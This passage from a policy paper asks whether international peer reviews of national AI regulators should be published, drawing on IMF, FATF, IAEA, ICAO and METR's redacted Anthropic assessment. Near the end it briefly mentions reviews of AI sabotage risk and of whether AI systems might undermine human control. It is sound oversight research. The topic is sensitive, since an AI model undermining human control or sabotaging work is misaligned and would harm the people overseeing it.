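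Of the directors who responded, 37 percent thought that staff had watered down reports because the government might otherwise refuse publication. Only about 11 percent thought staff had done so because the government might cooperate less in future. If the directors are right, some of the softening comes from the government's veto over publication, and a rule without a veto would remove that threat. The government would still have its other reasons to want a gentler text, and might want one even more because it could no longer keep a harsh report from the public.

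In the survey, about 80 percent of mission chiefs thought the policy protected staff from having to negotiate their reports, and 67 percent said governments respected this principle. These answers may be too favorable, because the IMF was asking its own employees whether they did their jobs candidly, and people used to leaving things out might not see this as a constraint.

The IMF drew a stronger conclusion than its survey supports. It reported that 85 percent of authorities and 58 percent of directors believed that opening Board papers to the public sooner would not affect candor. The questionnaire asked people to tick the statements they agreed with, and these percentages are the shares who did not tick the statement that earlier access would affect candor, some of whom may have had no opinion. The Federal Reserve's experience suggests more caution about relying on delay to protect candor,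 because members changed how they spoke even though nobody outside would read their words for five years.

### How far this evidence applies to states under review

The studies measured whether FOMC members disagreed with their chair when discussing a decision they were about to make, not whether they hid facts about their own institutions. The findings therefore apply mainly to reviewers, who also have to argue with colleagues and a team leader, and are much weaker evidence about whether a government would conceal a weakness.

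The Federal Reserve also published near-verbatim transcripts that named each speaker, a kind of record that peer reviews normally keep private. A published peer review gives the team's agreed conclusions, and even the FATF keeps its drafts, debates and evidence confidential. The closest equivalent in a peer review would be to publish the reviewers' interview notes or a recording of the members' debate. The FOMC results are a reason to be wary of doing that, but they don't show that publishing the final report would have the same effect.

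Other differences suggest that publication affects states more than it affected central bankers. A peer review usually comes out within months, while the officials criticised in it are still in office, whereas FOMC transcripts were published after five years. A state might also risk more than the embarrassment an FOMC member faced, such as a diplomatic quarrel or, in the case of AI, an attack on a laboratory whose poor security the report had revealed.

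The IMF evidence is closer to the case of a state under review, but it comes mostly from interviews and surveys, so it cannot show what the same people would have written in a confidential report. IMF economists are also full-time employees who may deal with the same finance ministry for years. A visiting AI regulator would depend less on the goodwill of the officials under review, but perhaps more on the goodwill of a home government that wanted good relations with the reviewed state.

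Concealment is the hardest of the three losses to study, because a weakness that nobody disclosed or discovered does not appear in any transcript or draft. A review body could partly measure it by comparing each state's self-assessment with what the reviewers later found. If states left out more of these findings when they expected publication than when they expected confidentiality, that would be evidence of concealment. States that choose confidentiality may have more to hide, so the fairest comparison would be within a single review, between findings the state expected to be published and findings it expected to stay confidential.

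## What public findings add to pressure for reform

The reviewed government receives the findings whether or not they are published. Publication lets people outside the government read them too, but it leads to reform only if some of these readers can make a minister face consequences for doing nothing. They might be members of parliament, state auditors, journalists, campaign groups, banks, investors, or other governments deciding whose products to allow into their markets.

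Reviews can also work without any of these readers. Lombardi and Woods (2008), in *The Politics of Influence*, found that IMF surveillance has an effect in aid-dependent countries, where the IMF has bargaining power. A government that needs IMF money may follow IMF advice even if nobody else sees it. To measure what publication adds, researchers need cases where the review stayed the same and only its readership grew.

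### Parliaments, auditors and the press

Parliaments can act on a finding most directly because they vote on laws and budgets. If a published report finds that an AI regulator has too few engineers, an opposition member can quote it when parliament votes on the regulator's budget, and a state auditor can check a year later whether the regulator has hired any. If the report is confidential, the head of the regulator can still show it to the finance ministry, but the ministry can refuse the money without anyone outside noticing.

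Journalists and campaign groups have no vote on the budget, so they mostly try to make findings harder for politicians to ignore, and they often fail. In the Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Make Oversight by International Institutions More Effective in National Debates*, Martin Edwards, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, reports little evidence of IMF advice in Congress, White House statements or the media during the 2011 American debate over the debt ceiling. The IMF and the World Trade Organization also warned Britain about the dangers of leaving the European Union, but a majority voted to leave.

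Edwards points out that international bodies compete with national governments and other sources of information, and argues that their findings matter most when they contain something nobody else has. Congress has its own budget analysts, so the IMF had little to add. A review of AI oversight could add more, because outsiders have few other ways to learn how often a regulator uses its powers. Edwards also advises international bodies to build lasting ties with groups that can use their findings. For AI, these might include consumer organisations, or small developers who follow the rules while a larger competitor ignores them.

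A review can also influence a government before it takes place. Edwards found that governments were less likely to impose trade restrictions in the years before a WTO review. But other governments discuss these reviews too, so the restraint may come partly from not wanting to face their questions.

### Borrowing costs after publication

The IMF provides an unusually good test of publication, because it was already writing confidential Article IV reports when it began letting members publish them in 1999. In *Does Transparency Pay?*, Glennerster and Shin (2008) examined whether governments that published could then borrow more cheaply. They studied 23 emerging markets from January 1999 to June 2002, by which time 12 had published a report. They measured borrowing costs by the spread, the extra interest investors demand on a government's dollar bonds compared with American government bonds.

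The IMF introduced two other kinds of disclosure at about the same time. Reports on standards and codes assess institutions such as banking supervision, and a data standard commits countries to releasing accurate statistics promptly. Glennerster and Shin compared each country's spread before and after it adopted each kind of disclosure, adjusting for movements common to all 23 countries.

Adopting all three lowered the spread by 11 percent on average, so a spread of 5 percentage points would fall to about 4.45. A country with that initial spread and foreign debt equal to half its GDP would save about 0.275 percent of GDP a year. When a country published only a short summary, from which investors could tell that it had chosen to withhold the full report, its spread rose by 10 to 16 percent.

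The effect of publishing an Article IV report depended heavily on what the country already disclosed. Adding up Glennerster and Shin's coefficients gives these changes in the spread after a first published report:

| What the country already disclosed | Simple before-and-after estimate | Estimate using the IMF's timetable (explained below) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the others | Down 25 percent | Down 39 percent |
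| A standards report | Down 13 percent | Down 17 percent |
| Data under the standard | Up 5 percent | Down 16 percent |
| Both | Up 17 percent | Up 6 percent |

The margins of error are wide, so the increases do not show that publication did harm. The pattern suggests that a published report is most useful when outsiders know little about the country. Glennerster and Shin similarly found that the data standard helped countries with large debt markets less, probably because private investors were already researching them.

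Of the three, standards reports are the most like a review of a regulator, but the evidence for their effect is the weakest. On their own they appeared to lower spreads by 21 percent, but the margin of error was large enough that the true effect could have been zero.

Borrowing may also become cheaper without reform. Glennerster and Shin offer two explanations for the fall in spreads. Investors may charge less because they are less uncertain, even if the government changes nothing. Or a government may be more likely to cut an unsustainable deficit once the IMF's criticism is public, and investors may expect this. Only the second explanation involves pressure for reform, and bond prices alone can't show which is right.

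### Which countries choose to publish

Comparing countries that publish with countries that don't can mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. *Who Reveals?*, a paper by Edwards, Kelsey Coolidge and Daria Preston, addresses the choice to publish. It is listed in the *Program of the 5th Annual Conference* (2012) of PEIO, a conference on the political economy of international organisations. Edwards's report on a research project from the same period, posted on the grants website Grantome, gives results for all IMF members from 1997 to 2008. Democracies and wealthier countries were more likely to release findings, and what bordering countries did influenced governments. The evidence that IMF borrowers were more open was weaker.

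This creates a selection problem for any study of borrowing costs. If countries that publish pay less interest, investors may be rewarding their wealth rather than their openness. Democracy is less likely to explain the difference, since Edwards found little evidence that democracies borrow more cheaply. Edwards also studied 22 emerging markets and found that, after controlling for economic factors, those that published had lower borrowing costs, saving almost 0.5 percent of GDP in the most conservative case.

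Glennerster and Shin accounted for lasting differences such as wealth by comparing each country with itself over time. But a government may publish only when its report contains good news, in which case investors might be reacting to the news rather than to its publication. Because the IMF discussed most countries every 12 months, Glennerster and Shin addressed this problem by using the date of a country's last confidential report to predict when it would first have a chance to publish. Poland, for example, had its last confidential discussion in March 1999 and published in March 2000.

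The timetable predicts only when a government has to choose whether to publish, so Glennerster and Shin predicted the choice itself from characteristics measured before the study period, such as income, the size of the debt market, the rule of law and region. They then estimated how spreads changed when the model predicted publication, whatever the country actually did. This estimate was larger than the simple estimate, although it should have been smaller if good news had inflated the simple estimate. Glennerster and Shin have no convincing explanation, but their new estimate is imprecise enough that the difference could be chance.

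Region could still bias the result. All the European countries in the sample published and none of the Asian ones did. Russia published in November 2000, while it was recovering from its 1998 default, so its spread would probably have fallen anyway. When Glennerster and Shin allowed for separate trends in each region, their overall conclusion held, but some individual effects were no longer statistically significant.

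The researchers also assigned the disclosures to random dates 1,000 times. In 81 of these trials, two of the three disclosures appeared to have significant effects, as they did in the real data, so a fluke is unlikely but possible. In a closely related study, Moretti got different results and warned that margins of error can be badly distorted if the analysis ignores how shocks to spreads persist over time. In a preliminary analysis, Moretti found that the effect of publishing an Article IV report came about six months after the decision. Publication probably lowered borrowing costs for countries that investors knew little about, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

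### A public list and a published report

An Article IV report runs to 20 or 30 pages and gives the country no grade, whereas a country is either on the FATF's grey list or not. Estimates of the list's effects are therefore poor evidence of what publishing a report would do.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, of which the FATF had listed 28. To account for other influences on capital flows, they used lasso, a machine-learning method, to select from 2,842 possible control variables those that helped predict either capital flows or listing. They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. Because they used quarterly GDP, a fall of this size lasting one quarter would equal about 1.9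 percent of a year's GDP.

The estimate ranged from 4.8 to 8.2 percent depending on the number of quarters counted around the announcement. Lasso also can't control for unmeasured factors, such as a corruption scandal that both frightened investors and drew the FATF's attention. Money had begun leaving listed countries a few quarters before the announcement, perhaps because residents knew more than foreigners did.

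Other researchers disagree about how much listing matters. Kida and Paetzold summarise five earlier studies, including one that found little systematic effect on bank flows to 38 tax havens and another that found 7 to 10 percent fewer payments into listed countries. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) casts doubt on whether markets enforce the FATF's standards at all. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Verastegui Lira (2026) compared inflows just before and just after listing and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, though that comparison would miss any earlier reaction. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, which weakens the reward for reform.

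*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) offers an explanation of why banks would react to a listing. A public indicator can move money if banks trust the organisation behind it and the countries it covers compete for capital. A bank can use the list to judge both a country's risk and what other banks are likely to do. Even a bank willing to accept the risk might leave if it expected others to leave. According to Kida and Paetzold, Morse estimated that listing reduced bank inflows by 15 to 16 percent in a sample of 39 countries, 10 of them listed.

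According to UCLA's summary of Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, banks in listed countries find it harder to borrow abroad, so they press their own governments for new laws. Reform comes because a powerful domestic industry is losing money and wants the country off the list.

Under its current procedures, the FATF normally publishes an evaluation and gives the country a year to improve before listing it, so banks can read about the country's weaknesses long before the listing. If they still react to the listing, they are probably responding to the label, or to the extra checks they expect to face, more than to new information about the country's laws.

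A review body could in principle publish a list and keep the reports confidential, and banks could still act on the list. Publishing the reports without a list would help legislators more, but the body should not expect anything like the effect on capital flows that Kida and Paetzold found.

### When publicity does little or does harm

Publication adds little when officials already want to act on the advice. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office recounts that the IMF began with a policy of not disclosing its consultations with members. The IMF could still advise governments under that policy. *Does “Toothless” IO Advice Matter?*, a study of IMF surveillance and natural resources, treats IMF economists as a source of ideas for governments that might want to manage their resources better. Officials can get such ideas from a confidential report just as well as from a public one.

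Publishing findings seems most useful when a government is divided, for instance when a regulator wants stronger powers and its minister is undecided. If the whole government opposes reform, it may ignore a public report as easily as a private one unless parliament or voters take up the issue. A public rebuke could also make a minister reluctant to accept a recommendation that would have been easy to accept in private, because doing so would look like giving in to foreigners.

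Readers can also misread a report, for instance by comparing its tone with that of reports on other countries. Edwards coded IMF surveillance reports for a random sample of 50 countries and found that larger countries and members of the UN Security Council received more positive reports, even after allowing for economic performance. A reader who took the tone at face value would rate powerful countries too highly. Investors seem to correct for much of this bias, since Edwards later concluded that the influence of larger countries had only a small effect on borrowing costs. Voters comparing AI regulators would have less information with which to correct for it.

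Rival governments can also use published findings. A government that wanted to protect its own AI companies could quote a critical review of another country's regulator as a reason to exclude that country's companies, even if its own regulator had the same weakness. This would be harder if every country's review were published, because the other country could point to the same finding in the first government's review.

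### Which of these routes exist for AI

Bond investors read IMF reports because they lose money if a government can't repay its debts. Weak AI oversight rarely affects repayment, so no lender has a similar reason to charge a government more for it. The domestic part of Morse's account may not apply to AI oversight either. Banks in a listed country want tougher laws because they lose business when the country is listed, whereas AI developers may prefer a regulator that lacks the staff to check their work. They would lobby for a better one only if a bad review lost them customers, insurance or access to a market.

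Governments are large customers and could refuse to buy AI systems from countries with poor oversight. But a procurement official mainly wants to know whether a particular product is safe, and a review of the seller's home regulator is only indirect evidence of that. A large buyer could ask the developer for test results or run its own tests. Smaller governments that can't do this might rely more on the review, but they have less power to make a developer's government act. They might also have no alternative supplier if only a few companies sold what they needed.

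Insurers care about accidents, so they could charge a developer more if nobody competent supervised it. But they insure individual companies, and they would probably learn more from a developer's own safety record than from the quality of its supervision. A careful company in a badly supervised country might therefore pay no extra. A published review would matter more where insurers had little information about individual companies, much as IMF reports seem to have mattered more for countries that investors knew little about.

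Market access is the closest substitute for pressure from banks. The certification scheme that Trager and colleagues propose would give developers a direct commercial reason to want better oversight at home. A country that exported a few AI products to a large market would have a strong reason to improve, but a country whose models everyone else relied on could probably defy a threat of exclusion. States could decide whom to exclude using findings shared confidentially, but publishing the findings would help other countries, and the companies that lost access, see whether the decision was about safety or trade.

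Parliaments can act on published findings without a new scheme or a market that prices oversight, because they already control the regulator's budget and powers. A finding about missing staff or unused powers shows them what to change. Pressure through parliament is strongest where legislators can challenge ministers and somebody keeps raising the issue after the first news reports. It is weak where parliament has little independence, and a review body can't fix that by publishing more.

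## Findings that could expose security weaknesses or trade secrets

Most findings are more useful for improving oversight than for exploiting its weaknesses. Members of parliament can vote for a bigger budget, for example, if they read that an AI regulator has too few engineers. But a spy who reads that nobody has checked how a country's developers guard their models might choose that country as a target. To identify the dangerous findings, a review body would have to ask who could misuse each one, whether they could learn it some other way, and how soon a repair would remove the danger.

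### Sorting findings by the harm they could do

A review of AI oversight would probably produce six kinds of findings that a government might want to keep private. The table below includes rules on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

| Finding | Who could misuse it | Could they learn it anyway? | When would the danger end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in the law | Developers that want to avoid a duty | Yes, by reading the law | When parliament closes the gap, though publication adds little danger before then |
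| Thin staffing at the regulator | Developers that hope nobody will check their work | Mostly, because they deal with the staff | When the regulator fills the posts |
| Untested rules on protecting model weights | Foreign intelligence services and criminals | Partly, by probing developers' defences | When developers repair what the tests reveal |
| Slow response to incidents | Attackers deciding when to strike | Partly, from past incidents | Perhaps within weeks, once the regulator has staff on call |
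| Facts about a named developer | Competitors and thieves | Sometimes, from the company's publications or former employees | On repair for a weakness; for a trade secret, when rivals work it out or it goes out of date |
| Knowledge drawn from intelligence | The targets of the spying | Rarely | Perhaps not for decades, if it would expose a source |

Publishing a finding that the law has a gap does almost no harm. The companies that would gain most from such a gap employ lawyers to look for one, so voters are the most likely to learn something new.

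Publishing a finding that the regulator is short of staff is a little riskier. A developer that learned the regulator had no biologist might test less carefully whether its models could help someone build a biological weapon. But a developer that had already submitted such tests would have noticed that nobody asked hard questions about them. Nuclear reviewers treat such findings as fit to publish. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* reported that a team reviewing the IAEA's own internal regulator recommended checking whether it had enough staff and money.

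A finding that the regulator has never tested its rules on model weights is harder to judge. A thief who read it would still have to find a way in, and a capable intelligence service has probably been trying already. Less capable criminals might learn more from it. The harm from a theft would also be permanent, because repairing the developer's defences afterwards wouldn't bring back the copied weights.

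Security weaknesses and trade secrets need different treatment. Publishing details of a weakness is usually safe once the developer has fixed it. The case for keeping a training method secret lasts as long as the method gives the company an advantage. Intelligence can stay sensitive even longer, and the reviewed state may not be free to release it if an ally supplied it. Reviewers can sometimes avoid disclosing sensitive material by basing the same finding on other evidence.

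The level of detail often matters more than the subject. Reviewers could describe one weakness in any of these ways:

- The regulator has never tested whether developers would notice the theft of model weights.
- Two of the country's four largest developers would not have noticed such a theft.
- A named developer does not monitor large transfers out of a particular storage system.

Legislators need only the first version to see that the regulator isn't doing its job. The second would also be useful to them, but it would encourage thieves to try to steal from all four companies. The third would help hardly anyone except the developer's engineers and a thief. In a country with only one large developer, however, leaving out the company's name doesn't protect it, because even the first version describes that company's situation.

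### Nuclear safety reports and nuclear security reports

The IAEA reviews how countries prevent nuclear accidents and how they prevent theft and sabotage, but the two kinds of report have opposite publication defaults. Its 2013 guidelines for safety reviews of regulators (IRRS missions) provide for publication after 90 days unless the host objects. Under the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), a security report stays secret if the host does nothing.

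The IAEA classifies every IPPAS report as highly confidential. It gives one copy to the host and keeps another that only staff with a need to know may read. It may not share any part of the report without the host government's express permission. Team members sign a confidentiality undertaking, and the host may also ask them to sign its own declaration. At the end of the mission, they return or destroy the sensitive information they have received or written down.

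The host also gets to formally confirm each expert before the IAEA sends the invitations. A government worried about the nationality of AI reviewers would probably want the same right.

Even with this much secrecy, states do not show reviewers everything. The host decides what sensitive information to share, and the IAEA acknowledges that a team may never see figures on how fast guards would respond or the "design basis threat", which describes the attackers a site must be able to withstand. Without this information, the team cannot judge whether the defences would work, so it reviews how the country evaluates them. Reviewers of AI oversight could similarly check that a regulator commissions competent tests of developers' security and follows them up, without reading the results.

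IPPAS also keeps some fairly harmless material secret. Its national module examines the law, the division of responsibilities and the licensing process, much as an IRRS mission does for safety. If the team found that two authorities each thought the other was in charge of something, that finding would go into the same highly confidential report as a flaw in a reactor's fence. This is practical because guarding a whole report is easier than sorting it line by line, and a host that feared a sorting mistake might never invite the team. IPPAS carried out 63 missions in 40 countries between 1996 and 2014, which suggests that many governments found the terms acceptable.

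The public learns little from these missions. After the first mission to Zimbabwe, Nuclear Engineering International named the places the team had visited, including two hospitals, and reported that the country was still establishing its nuclear security regime. It described the recommendations only as support for "enhancing and sustaining nuclear security", which was too vague for a Zimbabwean legislator to use to demand a specific change.

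The IAEA's booklet *International Physical Protection Advisory Service* describes 100 good practices from 100 missions, so regulators can copy what works even though the mission reports are confidential. An AI review body could publish good practices from its first few reviews at little risk, but voters would still not know which regulators were failing.

Secrecy can also keep professionals from learning from one another. The IAEA's *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations*, a guide to learning from past events, leaves out security events even though many of its recommendations would apply to them. It does so mainly because some of the information may be confidential. AI regulators could also lose useful lessons if a few secret details kept a whole subject out of their shared guidance.

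### Aviation security and tax data

ICAO makes a similar distinction between aviation safety and aviation security, but tells other governments more. It offers the results of its safety audits in an online viewer, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, a summary on a third-party site. Its security audits cover matters such as passenger screening and access to restricted parts of airports. Under ICAO's *USAP Principles*, only the audited state and ICAO staff who need the security report may read it.

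ICAO's other member states see two charts on a secure website. One shows how fully the country has put in place the main elements of a security oversight system, and the other shows how well it complies with international security standards. According to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*, its assembly of member states asked for this compromise so that governments would know about unresolved problems without the public learning sensitive details.

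For urgent dangers there is a faster procedure. ICAO uses it when a national authority lets flights or other aviation activities continue although critical security controls are not working, which puts international aviation at immediate risk. It goes as follows:

1. The auditors tell the state about the problem during the audit.
2. If an ICAO committee confirms it, the state receives the detailed finding in writing within 15 days of the debriefing that ends the audit.
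3. The state then has at most 15 days to fix the problem or reduce the danger.
4. If it fails, ICAO tells all member states that an unresolved concern exists, but not what it is.

A state therefore has about a month to act before other governments hear anything. Those governments can then take precautions for their own aircraft and citizens, but a would-be attacker who obtained the warning would not learn what the specific weakness was.

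The case for warning every member is weaker for AI than for aviation. Almost every country has aircraft or citizens flying to other countries, but fewer governments depend on any one AI developer. Those that have given a developer confidential data would want to know if its weights and systems were poorly protected. But a rival government could use the same information to steal the weights, and it would receive any warning sent to all members, as ICAO's is to its 193. An AI body could limit such warnings to governments that could show they were at risk, although the excluded members would probably object.

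Some states announce their security results voluntarily. Oman's aviation regulator, the CAA, publicised its February 2025 audit in *Oman Records Strong Performance in Aviation Security Compliance* (2025). The Nation's *ICAO audit shows strong improvement in Thailand’s aviation security standards* (2025) appeared the day after the auditors finished their work in Thailand. Both announcements were favourable, and neither amounts to publishing the audit report. If only states with good results announce them, readers may suspect the silent ones, but they can't tell whether a silent state had a poor result or never discusses security.

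The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, which the OECD hosts, makes a similar distinction. It publishes reviews of how well countries supply tax information to one another, but not its detailed assessments of how safely tax authorities store the information they receive, since these could help someone steal it.

| Organisation | Ordinary reviews | Security reviews |
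|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Public after 90 days unless the host objects (2013 guidelines) | Confidential unless the host expressly allows release (2014 guidelines) |
| ICAO | Results in an online viewer | Report for the audited state and some ICAO staff; charts and warnings for all member states |
| Global Forum | Published reports | Detailed assessments not published |

All three organisations can divide their findings this way because they review security separately. Reviewers of AI oversight would find this harder if one regulator were responsible for both testing models and protecting their weights, because the same staff shortage could weaken both. If the review body put everything about weights in a secret report, the public might read that the regulator tests models well and never learn that it ignores the theft of weights.

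### What a regulator may show foreign reviewers

Some information may never reach the reviewers. Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the authorities that apply it to protect business secrets, including source code. They must also protect national security, classified information, and inspections and investigations. They may ask for only the data they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

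A regulator under peer review probably could not demand extra documents from a developer just to show them to foreign reviewers. It might also have deleted the test results that would prove it had handled an old case well. It would do better to keep its own record of what it asked for, what it decided and why, leaving out the developer's technical details.

Article 78 lets the European Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the exchange is necessary and a confidentiality arrangement with the other country provides adequate protection. A reviewer from a British or Japanese regulator could therefore receive such information if an arrangement existed. It is less clear whether an international organisation's staff could, because the provision refers to the regulatory authorities of other countries. A review body would need to settle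 this before its team arrived.

A review of a single EU country might also miss the most sensitive files, because the Commission, rather than the national authorities, supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Reviewers would have to review the Commission as well to learn how Europe oversees the most capable models.

Trade-secret law protects less than companies sometimes suggest. In the EU, information qualifies if it is not generally known or easy to obtain, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The number of vacant posts at a regulator is not a developer's trade secret, and neither is the fact that the regulator has never asked for test results. A developer's training method could easily qualify. Publishing it would permanently destroy that protection, but sharing it with a few reviewers under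 a binding confidentiality agreement normally would not.

Federal law also makes it a crime for American officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, so an official who is unsure whether the law allows disclosure will probably refuse. The authorities may need the company's consent, as in the FSB's reviews of bank regulators. Developers could consent in advance for a defined set of documents, which reviewers would read at the regulator's office and not copy. A developer with a poor record might refuse, so reviewers should at least be able to report how many companies refused.

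### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example of public conclusions that rest on secret evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, assessed how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up the company's own research. Because Anthropic is a company, the case shows how redaction affects readers but not how a government would behave.

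Anthropic gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the evaluators saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

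METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the argument relies on missing evidence, which is much better than a summary that hides the gaps. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might have read it differently, and outsiders cannot check METR's reading.

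A related case shows how much a small omission can matter. In August, Anthropic published a risk report which said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. People who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect that they had.

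An outside reviewer who reads the full text does not necessarily check whether the redactions are justified. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by a Claude model, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and included a synopsis of the redactions in its review. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covered a February report, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence behind its claims. Reviewers of AI oversight would need explicit instructions to judge the redactions as well as the findings.

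Readers disagree about whether the November assessment was worth having on these terms. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control. That objection applies to states too. ICAO can summarise a security audit in two charts because governments have already agreed what good airport security involves. A chart about AI oversight would mean less without the evidence, since experts still disagree about what a regulator should measure.

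The dispute has since reached the British parliament. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that on 27 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment or an explanation of each redaction. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused by letter on 4 December. White gave a single reason for all the redactions, the same one as before, and accepted that they made METR's work hard for others to verify.

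The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) accepted there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but wrote that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The distinction is sound because Anthropic's stated worry is that other developers would read the material, and members of parliament are not developers. The company could still reasonably fear a leak, or similar demands from dozens of other parliaments.

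Anthropic's reason for the redactions also mixes commercial and public interests. Keeping research methods from competitors protects the company's lead and, if faster AI development is dangerous, the public as well. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly lists usefulness to malicious actors and commercial sensitivity as grounds for withholding information. A government defending its own AI industry could combine the two interests and describe both as national security.

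A peer review should need fewer redactions than METR did. METR was asking about the speed of research inside a company, and much of the best evidence on that is commercially valuable. Peer reviewers would be asking what a regulator does, and that information would have little commercial value.

### Telling danger from embarrassment

Secrecy gives the reviewed state time to repair a weakness before attackers hear of it, but it also spares a minister from explaining why the weakness was there. A government can want both at once, so asking about its motives would not help much. It is more useful to ask about the finding:

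1. Can the government name a kind of reader who could do harm with it, and describe how?
2. Would that reader be unable to learn it from the law, company publications or ordinary dealings with the regulator?
3. Would the danger remain if reviewers described the weakness in less detail?
4. Has the government started a repair, with a date for finishing it?
5. Would the government want the same secrecy if the result had been good?

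Suppose reviewers find that a minister left the post of chief regulator empty for 14 months. The government should not be able to withhold that finding, because it could hardly name an attacker who would benefit, and anyone could have noticed the vacancy. But the finding about the named developer's unmonitored storage system should stay secret until the developer has repaired the system. A thief could use the detail and probably could not get it elsewhere, and if reviewers removed it, the engineers would not know what to fix. In the meantime, the public could still read that the regulator had failed to check for such problems.

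The fourth question is the hardest to answer falsely over time. A government that fears an attack has a strong reason to fix the weakness quickly. If it asks for secrecy and has done nothing a year later, either it doesn't believe in the danger or it is neglecting it, and its parliament ought to know in both cases. The question does not work for trade secrets or intelligence sources, where there is nothing to repair. For those, the review body would have to ask from time to time whether the information was still valuable.

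If Oman can announce a strong security result, publishing a summary at that level of detail is evidently not dangerous in itself. A poor result, however, might attract attackers when a good one would not. States could avoid this dispute by agreeing how much detail to publish before anyone knows the results, so that a government could not choose openness only after doing well.

Secrecy can also weaken security if it delays repairs. As an invented example, suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance each month of stealing a developer's model weights while a weakness is secret, and a 3 percent chance once it is public. If the repair takes two years without outside pressure and six months with publicity, the chance of theft before the repair is about 21 percent with secrecy and 17 percent with publicity.

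| What happens to the finding | Months until repair | Chance of theft before repair |
|---|---|---|
| It stays secret with no deadline | 24 | 21 percent |
| The review body publishes it at once | 6 | 17 percent |
| It stays secret for six months, and the developer meets that deadline | 6 | 6 percent |
| It stays secret for six months, the developer misses the deadline, and publicity then forces a repair | 12 | 22 percent |

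Immediate publication is safer than indefinite secrecy here because it makes the repair four times faster. If publicity cut the repair time only to nine months, the chance of theft would be 24 percent and secrecy would be safer. A deadline gives the best result if the developer takes it seriously, and a missed deadline is hardly worse than none. Nobody knows the real monthly risks, and they would differ greatly between a lone criminal and an intelligence service. But a government that asks for secrecy should at least have to explain what will get the weakness repaired without publicity.

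Someone also has to check the government's answers. "National security" or "commercially sensitive" would not answer the first question, because neither phrase identifies a reader or an action. A full answer may itself be secret, so whoever checks it would need permission to see the material. The British committee was right to ask for a reason for each redaction, because a single reason given for a whole set may be true of most of them but also cover a few that are merely embarrassing.

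In cases that remain doubtful, a review body has a reason to withhold a finding at first, since it can publish the finding later but can't take it back once published. That reason is weaker than it looks when the finding concerns the protection of model weights. If a weakness stays open for years because nobody outside the government knows about it, thieves may find it on their own and steal the weights, and the developer can't undo that either.

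## Publication rules for a review of AI oversight

A government that dislikes its report can veto publication at the IMF and object to release at the IAEA. At the FATF, it can only dispute the text before the members adopt it.

| | IMF | IAEA (2013 guidelines) | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on publication | The reviewed state. Its silence normally counts as consent | The host. Its silence counts as consent | The members, when they adopt the report |
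| Clock | 14 days after the Board meeting, or up to 28 if the state asks for more time | 90 days after the IAEA sends the final report | Normally six weeks after adoption, though several recent reports took longer |
| Permitted cuts | Market-sensitive material, details of unannounced policies, confidential information | No rule for cutting passages from the final report | No deletion test, but the FATF tries to keep confidential information out of the text |
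| Cost of refusing | A public notice, and usually release after three years anyway. A borrower also puts its loan at risk | None | A member cannot refuse. A country that blocks another body's report risks referral and public listing |

The 90-day rule may no longer apply, because the IAEA replaced these guidelines in 2018.

### Six findings under three rules

Suppose a team reviews an invented country with two leading AI developers and reports that:

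1. The regulator has no legal power to demand tests before a model's release.
2. It has filled only 4 of its 15 technical posts.
3. It has never inspected whether developers follow the rules on protecting model weights.
4. A developer, which the report names, told the regulator about a serious incident 40 days late, and the regulator did nothing.
5. The government plans to require licences for large training runs from January but has not announced this.
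6. The regulator and the cybersecurity agency rehearse incidents together twice a year, a practice worth copying.

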